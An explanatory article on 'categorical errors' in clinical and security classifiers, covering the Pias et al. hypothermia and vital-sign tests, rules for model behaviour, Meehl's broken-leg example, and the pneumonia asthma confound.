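# Categorical errors in learned classifiers: confident scores that break real-world rules

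## What is a categorical error, and how does it differ from an ordinary mistake?

Researchers have trained computer models that use two days of vital signs from intensive care, such as temperature, pulse and breathing rate, to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) gave one of these models, a neural network, artificial patient records in which every vital sign was healthy except body temperature, which was below 34 °C. That is severe hypothermia, and any nurse who saw the chart would act on it. The model put the risk of death between 0.01 and 0.08, well below the 0.22 that triggers an alarm in this set-up.

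A model of this kind is a classifier, a function that takes the recorded features of a case (a patient's temperature, the number of links in an e-mail) and sorts the case into one of two classes. It outputs a risk score between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability of the bad outcome. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the system flags any case that scores at or above it. Pias and colleagues used records kept out of training to choose the threshold that best balanced missed deaths against false alarms. A threshold well below one half is common when the bad outcome is rare, and only about 13% of the patients in their data died.

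Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and convert the total into a score only at the end. A score of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a score of 0.22 to −1.27 and a score of 0.02 to −3.89. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the total, so several reassuring vital signs can cancel a single alarming one.

During training, a program adjusts the amounts to make the average loss over thousands of past cases as small as it can. The loss for one case measures how far the score was from what happened. The usual choice, log loss, is −ln(p) if the bad outcome occurred and −ln(1−p) if it did not. If a patient dies, the loss is 3.9 for a score of 0.02 and 1.5 for a score of 0.22. For one patient among 20,000, that difference changes the average loss by about 0.0001.

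A categorical error is a score on the wrong side of the threshold for a case that a domain rule settles. The rule comes from knowledge of the field, such as physiology or the workings of a file format, and usually rests on a decisive feature, which settles the case whatever the other features are. The rule determines how to class the case, not what will happen. Some patients with a temperature of 33 °C go home well, but a score of 0.05 for them is still a categorical error because, on the evidence available at the time, somebody should have looked at them. Since the error is defined relative to a rule, good scores will count as errors if the rule is badly drawn. For example, doctors sometimes cool patients on purpose after a cardiac arrest, so a ward that does this would need an exception to the rule "below 34 °C".

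"Categorical error" is not a standard term, and it is unrelated to the "category mistake" of philosophy, a term coined by Gilbert Ryle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives the example "The number two is blue", which is odd in a way that plain falsehoods are not. A risk of 0.05 for a freezing patient, by contrast, is meaningful but wrong.

Machine-learning researchers use several terms for this problem. Pias and colleagues use "low responsiveness" for a score that fails to react to a substantial change in the input. Others use "monotonicity violations" when a score moves the wrong way, or "constraint violations" when a model's outputs break a stated rule. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) instead defines "responsiveness" as the probability that a random feasible change to a case x puts the model's output in a chosen target set.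 More responsiveness in this sense can be good, as when a rejected loan applicant can change the decision, or bad, as when bot operators can evade a platform's detection.

### Three kinds of rule

Write f(x) for the score that a classifier gives to case x. A direction rule states that raising a given feature must never lower the score. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, express it as a condition on pairs of cases that differ only in feature j:

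for all x and x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every other feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Researchers also call this a monotonicity constraint. One example in the paper is detecting cryptojacking, in which a web page uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many "web workers", so a page with more workers should look more suspicious, all else equal. In a worked example, an automatic checker finds that a classifier scores a page with one worker higher than an otherwise identical page with three. This pair is enough to show that the classifier breaks the rule. Other rules run in the opposite direction. Followers cost a spammer money, so a Twitter account with more of them should look less suspicious. Body temperature has no single direction because both ends of the scale are dangerous, so direction rules for it require first splitting it into two features, degrees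 too low and degrees too high.

A floor rule sets a minimum score whenever a stated condition C holds:

for all x: if C(x), then f(x) ≥ m

If the condition is "temperature below 34 °C" and the minimum m is 0.22, the hospital model breaks this rule on the hypothermia cases above.

Output rules concern several predictions about the same case, and state which combinations are possible. A patient who has died by month six has also died by month nine, so the label "dead by month six" may not appear together with "alive at month nine". For predicted probabilities of survival S the same rule reads:

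for all times t₁ < t₂: S(t₁) ≥ S(t₂)

A model that estimates the risk of death by each date separately can give a later date a lower risk than an earlier one, which is impossible. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) reports how often this happens before any correction. With a time grid of size 20, one model pretrained on tabular data produced a survival curve that rose somewhere for 9.1% of the test cases. The rises averaged about 0.01, and most would never matter to a user. They matter when the two values fall on either side of a threshold. If the risk of death is 0.225 by month six and 0.215 by month nine, a patient is labeled dead by month six but alive at month nine under a threshold of 0.22. At least one of those labels must be wrong, but the rule doesn't determine which.

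A model can satisfy a direction rule and still fail to flag a patient in danger. Suppose a patient scores 0.02 at normal temperature and 0.03 at 33 °C. The score rises with the danger, as the rule requires, but stays far below a threshold of 0.22. In log-odds, the drop in temperature adds 0.42, while reaching the threshold would take 2.63. A direction rule constrains the sign of a feature's effect but not its size, and even a model that does not use temperature satisfies it. A model can also break the rule and still flag the patient, as when its score falls from 0.60 to 0.50 as the patient gets worse but remains above the threshold.

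Under a direction rule, if the model flags x, it also flags any x′ that differs from x only in being worse on the feature in question, because f(x′) ≥ f(x). The rule doesn't ensure that the model flags any case to begin with, so it can't make a feature decisive on its own. A floor rule ensures this directly when its minimum score is set at the flagging threshold.

### Meehl's broken leg

The worry that a formula will leave out a decisive fact is older than machine learning. The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgement with statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the book's most famous example. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday the professor has a broken leg. The table still gives a probability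 of 0.9, but anyone who knows about the leg will put it near zero.

People often cite the story as an argument for human judgement. Meehl drew a more awkward conclusion from it. He granted that a clinician may notice the unusual fact and be right. But a clinician who declares "this one is different" is making a kind of prediction, and one can count how often predictions of that kind come true. If the count is worse than the table's, Meehl advised ignoring the clinician. In the book's closing words, "always the actuary will have the final word." Later counts mostly favoured the formulas. Recht cites a meta-analysis of 136 predictions from 2000 in which mechanical methods were better than clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of cases and about level in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. (How people fare when they have a formula's score in front of them and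 override it is a narrower question, with evidence of its own.)

Recht thinks the contest is close to rigged, for a reason that also bears on categorical errors. Meehl judges a forecaster by the average score over N people, (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ), where pᵢ is the prediction for person i, yᵢ is what happened, and S scores the prediction against the outcome. Everyone with the same recorded features x must get the same prediction, so we can group people by their features and find the best prediction for each group separately. Under squared error, that prediction is q(x), the share of the group for whom the event occurred. Once both sides agree to be judged by averages, the winning strategy is to look up past rates, as long as the future resembles the past.

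Noticing the broken leg barely improves a forecaster's average score, even though the insight is correct. Suppose the professor has a broken leg on one Friday in a thousand. The prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81 on that Friday, against an average of 0.09 on the others. Someone who notices the leg and predicts zero reduces the average error over the thousand Fridays by about 0.0008, or less than 1%.

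The table in the professor's case had no column for broken legs, so no calculation from it could have accounted for one. The hospital model had the hypothermic patient's dangerously low temperature in its data and still produced a low score. That failure is worse but easier to address, because a program can check a written condition against data it already holds. Meehl's test applies to written conditions as much as to hunches, since one can collect the Fridays with broken legs, or the patients below 34 °C, and count the outcomes.

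### Random error, poor calibration and adversarial examples

Most of a classifier's mistakes are ordinary. If 1,000 patients without any decisive feature each score 0.05 and 50 of them die, the deaths reveal no fault in the classifier, because nothing in the records distinguished those patients from the other 950. Such errors are scattered, whereas categorical errors recur wherever the condition holds and tend to reappear in a new sample of the data.

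*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) gives a clear example of a categorical error. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues trained models on 435 patients from a British trial to predict whether bladder cancer would come back, and refitted each model on 50 subsets of those patients. In a simple logistic regression, carcinoma in situ, which clinical guidelines treat as a sign of higher risk, lowered the predicted risk in all 50 fits. The patients' records also tended to associate it with lower risk, so drawing more samples from them could not have corrected the error.

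A classifier can make categorical errors even when it is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. Calibration is averaged over all cases with the same score, so it can hide large errors in a small group. Suppose 1,000 patients score 0.05, and 15 of the 20 who are hypothermic die, along with 35 of the other 980. The score is perfectly calibrated because 50 of the 1,000 die, but it is far too low for the hypothermic patients, whose death rate is 75%. Pias and colleagues had calibrated their models before testing them.

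Recalibration does not fix violations of a direction rule either. The standard methods replace each score with an increasing function of itself, so they cannot correct the order of two wrongly ordered scores. Abbas and colleagues saw this in their main model, built with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Recalibration brought the model's calibration slope to the ideal value of 1.00 but left the reversed effects in place.

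Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to change a model's prediction. The output changes even though nothing important in the input has, whereas in the hypothermia case something important has changed and the output hardly moves. Pias and colleagues warn that the usual remedy for adversarial examples, training a model to resist small perturbations by limiting how fast its output can change with its input, may make it less sensitive to a patient's decline. Categorical errors can occur without an attacker, but in security, an attacker who discovers that a detector underrates a decisive feature will exploit that weakness.

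### High accuracy with a high violation rate

The violation rate is the number of cases in which the model breaks a rule, as a share of the cases the rule covers. A floor rule covers only the cases that meet its condition, which may be a tiny part of the whole. For example, an invented hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are hypothermic, and 60 of those 100 will die. The model flags only 10 of the hypothermic patients, and all 10 die. It makes 450 mistakes among the other 9,900 patients. The right-hand column shows the results if the hospital adds a floor rule that flags every hypothermic patient.

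| | Model alone | Model with floor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothermic patients flagged | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Mistakes among the hypothermic | 50 (missed deaths) | 40 (false alarms) |
| Mistakes among the other 9,900 | 450 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Violation rate | 90% | 0% |

The rule catches 50 deaths that the model missed, and accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points. A developer comparing the two systems by accuracy alone would probably attribute the difference to noise.

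A model that often breaks real-world rules can rank real patients about as well as one that follows them. For each patient, Abbas and colleagues moved one feature to the next-worse value that occurred in the data and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 47.5% of these comparisons, averaged over seven features for which clinical guidelines give a direction. They then refitted the model with direction rules built in, which made the figure zero by construction. The AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that a patient whose cancer returned scores higher than one whose cancer did not. It was 0.718 without the rules and 0.723 with them, a difference well within chance.

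Ordinary testing misses such violations partly because it checks each case only as it occurred. Cheon and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy on individual cases does not show how its output will change when a case changes. Labels for checking this seldom exist, since nobody observes the same patient both warm and cold. A rule makes this check possible by stating in advance what the answer for the altered case must satisfy, so testers can generate as many altered cases as they like.

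The number of test cases needed depends on the claim. If 299 randomly drawn cases contain no violations, that is enough to conclude, at the 5% error level, that the violation rate is below 1%, according to a formula that Cheon and colleagues give for a closely related test. This conclusion applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample, and violations may remain elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish local properties, which developers can confirm for most inputs in a test set, from global properties, which hold for every possible input. They want global properties for security classifiers because the mix of inputs shifts after deployment and attackers can look for inputs missing from the test set.

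## How do hospital risk models score patients who are plainly in danger?

The hypothermic patients who scored no higher than 0.08 were part of a much larger set of tests. Pias and colleagues, working with the computer scientist Danfeng (Daphne) Yao at Virginia Tech, trained standard models on public medical data. They wrote artificial records of patients in serious danger and counted how many the models flagged. These were research models of kinds common in medical papers, so the results apply to a hospital's own software only to the extent that its vendor built it similarly.

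Two of the four datasets cover intensive care. MIMIC-III supplied 21,139 records, 13.2% from patients who died in hospital. eICU, which pools several hospitals, supplied 30,681, 11.5% from patients who died. Each intensive care record holds 48 hours of readings for 17 vital signs and related measurements. The other two datasets come from the US National Cancer Institute's cancer register. One covers 248,751 breast cancer patients, 12.7% of whom died within five years, and the other covers 205,555 lung cancer patients, 84% of whom died within five years.

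Most of the intensive-care results concern three models: logistic regression, an LSTM and a channel-wise LSTM. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results to get a score in log-odds. It cannot take a time series as input, so the team summarized each record as 714 numbers, such as the mean and the maximum of a vital sign over the last quarter of the stay. An LSTM ("long short-term memory") is a neural network that processes the record hour by hour and carries information forward. The channel-wise LSTM, which gave the hypothermic patients their low scores, processes each vital sign separately before combining them. It has 153,025 adjustable parameters, about twenty times as many as the plain LSTM.

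### Making the artificial patients

Each test case starts from a "seed", the real record of a patient who survived and whose average readings were all in the ideal range. To test a single vital sign, a program steps through the range of values that occur in the data. For each value, it generates 48 hourly readings that vary randomly around it and leaves the rest of the seed unchanged. For example, a patient might breathe dangerously slowly for two days while every other reading stays healthy. The team made 7,075 cases this way, another 42,500 by changing two vital signs, and 126,950 by changing several at once, up to six: both blood pressures, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. Another 970 cases vary the patient's level of consciousness.

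The last 12 cases come from a different procedure, gradient ascent. Unlike training, it leaves the model f fixed and changes the patient's record x, in small steps of size η that increase the loss L:

x ← x + η ∇ₓL(f(x), y)

The seed patient survived (y = 0), so the loss rises with the risk score, and each step moves the record towards the point where the model would raise an alarm. The resulting records show patients getting worse over the two days, for example with a steadily falling temperature. Together the procedures produced 177,507 cases.

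### Vital signs and coma scores

The table shows how many of the dangerous cases each model flagged after training on MIMIC-III. The threshold was 0.22.

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in the critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in the critical range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
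| Three vital signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When only one vital sign was abnormal, each model missed a different set of dangerous values. The channel-wise LSTM gave patients with rapid breathing an average risk of 0.05, and its score hardly changed for abnormal glucose or low oxygen. The plain LSTM responded much more to rapid breathing and low body temperature, and it was the only one of the three whose score rose for both high and low systolic blood pressure. Its score barely changed for low oxygen, and neither LSTM detected slow breathing. Logistic regression handled low oxygen better, but it responded to at most one end of the range for each vital sign. This is unavoidable because it uses a weighted sum, and a sum that rises as temperature climbs must fall as temperature drops.

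The order of the models reversed when several vital signs were abnormal. The channel-wise LSTM went from worst to best, while logistic regression dropped to 6.2%. With six vital signs critically high, the regression gave every artificial patient a lower risk than the healthy seed. Thirteen of the 17 vital signs had negative coefficients, so raising several of them together tended to lower the log-odds.

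The consciousness tests use the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which doctors rate a patient's eye-opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6. A total of 8 or less means severe injury. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk near zero to 15 severe combinations of ratings, including that of a patient with a total of 8 who opens both eyes but speaks only in stray words and does not move. Its scores were also inconsistent. Of two patients with full marks for eyes and speech, the one who did not move got a risk of 0.01, while the one who could still make an abnormal bending movement got 0.58. Logistic regression did best on these tests, giving the severe cases a risk of at least 0.3.

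The LSTM's results on worsening patients deserve less credit than the table suggests. The program built those 12 records by raising the LSTM's score, and the records the LSTM flagged averaged 0.22 or 0.23, right at the threshold. Whether the LSTM flags such a record therefore depends largely on where the program stopped. The program did not use the other two models' scores, so their misses are more informative.

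### The cancer models

The breast cancer model, a small neural network, predicts the chance of surviving five years and raises an alert when that chance falls below 0.71. Enlarging the tumour alone never triggered an alert. Adding cancerous lymph nodes triggered an alert in 74.4% of cases in the most advanced category and in none of the cases in the two milder ones. With tumour size, lymph nodes and grade (how aggressive the cells are) all set to their worst categories, the model flagged 90% of the cases made from survivors' records and 98.9% of those made from the records of patients who had died.

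On average, the model classified 48.9% of the test cases correctly, whereas earlier work reported about 90% for the patients who died in ordinary test data. The lung cancer model flagged 80.1% of the tumour-size cases and 92.9% of the lymph-node cases, though it had learned from data in which most patients died.

These figures are weaker evidence than the intensive-care ones because they rely on a poor rule for deciding which patients should be expected to die. The team labeled a case as an expected death if it had any tumour in the three size categories tested, any cancerous lymph nodes, or a grade of 2 or more. Yet in the article's data, 81% of breast cancer patients with grade 3 survived (66,121 of 81,749), as did 79% of those with grade 4. When the team changed survivors' records to grade 4, the model flagged 6.7% of them, and the team counted the rest as failures. A predicted risk of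 about 0.2 would match the outcomes of real grade 4 patients.

Another weakness of the tumour-size test is that it runs up to 986 mm, the largest value in the data, which would be a tumour almost a metre across. The model's lack of response at that size shows that it makes little use of tumour size alone, but is much weaker evidence of how many real patients it would fail.

### Where the 66% comes from

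News coverage of the study centred on the finding, stated in its abstract, that the mortality models "fail to recognize 66% of the injuries". Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reported that the models recognised 34% of patient injuries on average, and added that about 65% of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models. The 65% comes from a separate survey of the products that hospitals use, and the study tested none of those products, so the two figures together don't show that software in most hospitals misses two thirds of dying patients.

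The article's main text does not show how the team computed the 66%. The six percentages in the first two rows of the table average 36.5%, a figure the article also prints, which leaves 63.5% missed. The single-vital results alone would give 67.4%. Elsewhere the article uses "injury" mostly for the coma cases, so the 66% may average those in too. Including them would give 66% if the three models flagged about 29% of the coma cases. In *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies*, a dissertation that includes the study, Pias (2025) rewords the claim as 66% of "the test cases involving injuries", which is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it.

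This kind of average also gives small and large tests equal weight. Cases with several abnormal vital signs outnumber those with only one by 24 to 1, and pooling all the cases would lower the share missed to about 60%. But a hospital would run one model, and the share missed among cases with several abnormal vital signs ranges from 31% for the channel-wise LSTM to 94% for logistic regression.

### More weight on the deaths, or a bigger model

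Deaths are rare in the intensive-care data, so the models may have had too few to learn from. Pias and colleagues tried two standard remedies. Oversampling adds artificial death records until deaths are as common as survivals. The methods SMOTE and AdaSyn create these records by blending existing ones. Reweighting makes each death count for more in the loss.

Neither oversampling nor reweighting helped much. After SMOTE, the LSTM still gave low scores to patients with a critically high breathing rate, temperature or blood pressure. AdaSyn improved the response to high systolic pressure but did poorly elsewhere. Reweighting slightly improved the eICU model's response to low blood pressure but worsened the MIMIC-III model's response to similar cases. In the lung cancer model, oversampling weakened the response to tumour size.

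All these methods reuse the deaths already on file. If two patients died with temperatures of 36 °C and 38 °C, blending their records cannot produce one at 33 °C. Extreme readings are rare in the data, and for individual vital signs the patients who died look much like those who lived. A fitted model is poorly constrained where it has few examples, and data cleaning can remove even those few. In *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery*, researchers discarded values that exceeded three times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) and replaced them with estimates. The raw data included obvious errors, such as glucose readings of 99,999, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the discarded values may have been real.

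A transformer, the more powerful type of network behind today's language models, responded more strongly than the LSTM to rapid breathing and low body temperature. Its risk curve for systolic pressure rose at both ends, though only weakly at the low end. It still failed to flag critically slow breathing or high temperature, and its scores on the eICU tests fluctuated widely. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most vital signs but not to critically rapid breathing. Two other tree-based methods, XGBoost and AdaBoost, barely responded to any vital sign.

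### How much the tests can bear

The 177,507 cases come from very few people. All the vital-sign cases derive from five seed patients, and the worsening cases from three more. If one of the five was unusual, thousands of cases are unusual in the same way. The study's error bars reflect repeated training runs of the same model, so they do not show how much the results would change with five other patients. The seed patients also had to have steady, ideal readings, which are uncommon in intensive care.

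Doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, including all 12 worsening ones. According to the article's note on contributions, the medical feedback came from two of its co-authors. The team inferred the other 177,489 labels from published ranges for healthy people, counting a patient as an expected death if a reading stayed in a critical zone for two days. In the article's graphs, the critical zones begin where the normal range ends, so a patient just over the line counts the same as one at the extreme, although few doctors would expect the first to die. There is also little penalty for false alarms, because nearly all the cases are labeled "death" and a model that flagged everybody would get an almost perfect result.

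Some of the test patients are implausible. Someone who breathes far too slowly for two days will not keep a normal oxygen level, and in real records a single extreme value is sometimes caused by a faulty sensor. The coma tests include every combination of the three ratings, and the article highlights a patient who neither opens an eye nor moves but holds a fully coherent conversation. Cases with several abnormal vital signs are more plausible, and the channel-wise LSTM did far better on them. This suggests that its trouble with single abnormal vital signs came partly from the normal readings around them.

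Pias and colleagues measured how far their cases lie from the training data with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values must be shifted to turn it into another. The distance was 12.4 for the ordinary test set and 33.4 for the multi-vital cases. They concede that poor results are "somewhat expected" so far from the training data, but argue that such patients can turn up on a real ward and that a model that cannot handle them is unfit for clinical use.

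That answer works for hypothermia or slow breathing, which do occur in hospital patients, but not for the impossible combinations. A more direct check would be to examine the scores of real patients in the held-out data whose temperature fell below 34 °C, but the main text does not report one.

The results are most robust where the score moved the wrong way. Calling these errors only requires agreeing that six critically high vital signs are worse than six healthy ones, not that the artificial patient would die. By this lenient standard, logistic regression failed on every case, the LSTM on about a third of 12,694, and the channel-wise LSTM on fewer than a tenth. The scores for the two coma patients who differed only in movement show the same kind of error.

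### Directional testing

Checking only the direction of a change is a general method. Software engineers call it metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output nobody knows. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, set out a version for hospital models. The tester takes a patient's record x, applies a change φ that makes the patient sicker, and requires that

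f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance, here 0.01. For changes that should make no difference, such as a different entry for race, the two scores must lie within 0.05 of each other.

Wu and colleagues propose 12 such rules for intensive care, ten of them directional. For example, the predicted risk must not fall if blood lactate rises above 4 mmol/L, oxygen saturation drops by five points or the coma score drops by three. The temperature rule applies both above 38.3 °C and below 36 °C. They cite a clinical guideline or similar source for each rule, and a filter discards altered patient records with physically impossible readings. Before testing models trained on MIMIC data, they plan to have two or three intensive-care doctors review each rule, and to check its direction against data from real patients.

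Checking a medical rule against patient data could make a correct rule look wrong. In the bladder cancer records that Abbas and colleagues studied, for example, carcinoma in situ tended to go with lower risk, contrary to the correct medical rule. If the data and a rule disagree, the tester should go back to the doctors before anyone drops the rule.

So far Wu and colleagues have run only a pilot, on 61 test patients from a public heart disease dataset. Oddly, a logistic regression with a respectable AUC of 0.871 broke the rule for blood pressure in 67% of cases, for cholesterol in 80% and for ST depression, a warning sign on a heart tracing, in 87%. The researchers conclude that the model learned directions that conflict with medical knowledge.

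Reversed labels would produce much the same pattern. The paper reports that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, whereas in the original records a slight majority did not. If someone had swapped the two labels, a sound model would appear to treat warning signs as protective. The AUC would not reveal the swap, since it is the same when training and test labels are both reversed. In that case, the directional test found a real fault in the data rather than in what the models had learned.

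The pilot's other experiment is less convincing than the paper's abstract suggests. The team flipped the sign of every blood pressure reading and retrained the models. The AUC changed by at most 0.007. The violation rate had been between 31% and 67%, and it fell to zero because the filter excluded every patient for having negative blood pressure. A range check on the inputs would have caught the same fault.

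A model that ignores a vital sign passes every directional test on it, so testers also need to check whether the score reaches the threshold. The critical-zone tests do this, but they again depend on labels, so doctors have to agree on which patients the model should flag.

The framework of Cheon and colleagues partly addresses the problem of implausible patients. The tester specifies which changes are feasible and what else changes as a result, then draws many altered cases at random. In their example from content moderation, an account that posts more often will usually also post more links. Similarly, a patient who breathes too slowly would also have falling oxygen. Experts may disagree about these links, so the framework lets a tester check whether a model fails under every proposed version or only under some.

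*Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) simulates a whole hospital. The models under test performed about as well on the synthetic records as on real ones, which suggests that the artificial patients resemble real ones. The simulation can add a mass-casualty incident, with more arrivals, fewer resources or delays in care. Researchers have begun to test language models in a similar way. *DeVisE* (2025) varies the vital signs in intensive-care records and examines how the models' predictions of death change.

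### Adding medical knowledge

Adding artificial extreme cases to the training data has brought only small gains so far. *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025) describes models that predict death within three years of a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. One neural network still caught only 10% of the deaths after synthetic edge cases were added to its training set. The best-calibrated model in the study, TabPFN, caught almost none. Pias and colleagues doubt that this approach can work in general, because critical patients can vary too much for any training set to cover.

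Pias's dissertation adds medical knowledge to the model in two ways. The first is a soft constraint, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the model breaks a rule, though the trained model can still break it. The second combines the trained model with a decision tree built from clinical rules. Pias reports that recall, the share of dangerous cases flagged, improved by 27% for critically high glucose and by 7% over the full set of glucose tests. The new models detected severely abnormal glucose with 94% to 99% accuracy.

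Much of that improvement is to be expected. If training penalises a model for ignoring high glucose, and the test consists of artificial patients with high glucose, a good result mainly shows that the penalty worked. Early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder test because it is an actual clinical task. On that task, the version with the decision tree improved accuracy by 4%.

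## How can a dangerous condition come out of the data as protective?

The hospital models missed some dangerous readings because their training data contained few of them. A model can also treat a dangerous condition as protective even when the condition is common and well recorded. The best-known case comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One program learned if-then rules from patient records, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor.

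### The pneumonia project

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a rule learner. The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The team trained the models on 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

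The 1997 paper lists asthma among its 46 variables but does not report the rule, which comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients, so the rule described a real pattern in the records.

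The team presumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they had trained on the same data, but could not inspect them to check. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about other patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression, although its AUC was about 0.02 lower than the networks' on these data and 0.09 lower on another pneumonia dataset. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a single visible coefficient that anyone could change.

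A directional test could have settled the question about asthma, but not about conditions that nobody thought to test.

The explanation for the pattern is partly a guess. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the doctors on the project call the pattern "probably" real and add that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If these patients survive because of intensive care, the benefit disappears when they go home, but if they survive because they arrive at an earlier stage of the illness, some of it may remain. The database could also have contributed, because it held only inpatients. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia and sent similar patients without asthma home, the asthmatics on file would be the milder cases. None of these accounts measures how much each cause contributed.

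### Risk under past care

Suppose that asthmatics with pneumonia die at a rate of 20% without intensive care and 5% with it, and that 95% of them receive it. The death rate in the records is then

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0575

or 5.75%, against 11% for everyone else. A model trained on these records will correctly give asthmatics a score of about 0.06. If doctors carry on as before, about 58 of the next 1,000 asthmatics will die, as predicted. But if the hospital starts sending home every patient who scores below 0.08, all 1,000 lose intensive care and 200 die.

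The score accurately predicts outcomes under past care, but it is the wrong basis for deciding what care a patient needs. Training estimates P(death | x), which averages over the treatments that patients like x used to get, while the decision depends on P(death | x, sent home). Patients without asthma had an 11% risk of death. In log-odds, the risk for patients with asthma is 0.71 below that level under past care and 0.70 above it if they are sent home.

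The same score can be correct for another purpose. Caruana gives the example of an insurer setting money aside for future care. The insurer needs to know how many asthmatics will survive under the treatment they actually get, so the lower risk is the right estimate to use.

Cooper and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 1997 and stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this assumption with their data. They could have tested it by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but they considered that unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

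*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study from the project, had better data. It covered 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. The outcome it used was also broader, and included severe complications and admission to intensive care for emergencies such as respiratory failure. This makes a dangerous condition less likely to look protective, because a patient with respiratory failure is recorded as having a bad outcome even if intensive care saves them.

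The test results don't establish that the model could safely choose which patients to treat at home. The best model, a neural network with an AUC of 0.863, would have assigned 394 of the 686 test patients to home treatment. Five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome, the same number as among the 280 patients whom doctors sent home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the paper's counts imply that three of the five dire outcomes occurred among them. Nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. If 10% of them had done badly there, the model's error rate would have been 3.8%. The paper's estimate that the model could save about $1.5 billion a year assumes that their outcomes would have been the same.

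Better calibration cannot solve this problem. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a small example in which a patient's outcome is Y = X + N·A plus noise, where X is a known feature, A the amount of treatment and N its effect per unit. If past patients received an average amount μ, regardless of X, the best prediction from X alone is X + N·μ. This prediction reveals only the product N·μ, so a strong treatment that doctors gave in small amounts looks the same as a weak one that they gave in large amounts. In the example, a decision-maker who does not know μ draws the wrong conclusion from a perfectly calibrated prediction and gives up a treatment that works. The same decision-maker keeps the treatment when told the true μ.

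Sometimes the records contain no information about the risk without treatment. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana describes a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. If the staff never miss a dose, the hospital's data can't show the risk without aspirin. In the asthma example, the 5% who didn't receive intensive care provide some evidence, but doctors probably chose the mildest cases to go without it, so even their death rate could be misleading.

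Reversed effects of this kind are still common. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that models often give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient with the opposite sign to their causal effect. A likely reason is that doctors prescribe the drugs to people already at risk. Fixing the coefficient at the value known from causal evidence makes the model predict less accurately. The paper therefore proposes using an ordinary predictive model for a patient's first assessment and a separate model for what happens when the treatment changes.

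### Blanks recorded as normal

Another problem with the pneumonia records is that the company that compiled them entered a zero both when a measurement was normal and when the patient's chart did not mention it. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody can tell the two cases apart afterwards.

Most patients have a zero recorded for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and Caruana and colleagues found that their model predicts a lower risk for these patients. They suggest that a zero means the doctor did not order the test because the patient looked healthy. So the model partly relies on doctors' impressions, and it would lose that information if a hospital began testing everyone.

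Heart rate is recorded as zero for 91% of the patients, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy people. The model's risk curve is flat across that range because the training data has no values there. If a hospital connected the model to a bedside monitor, the model would receive values such as 75, which were absent from its training data.

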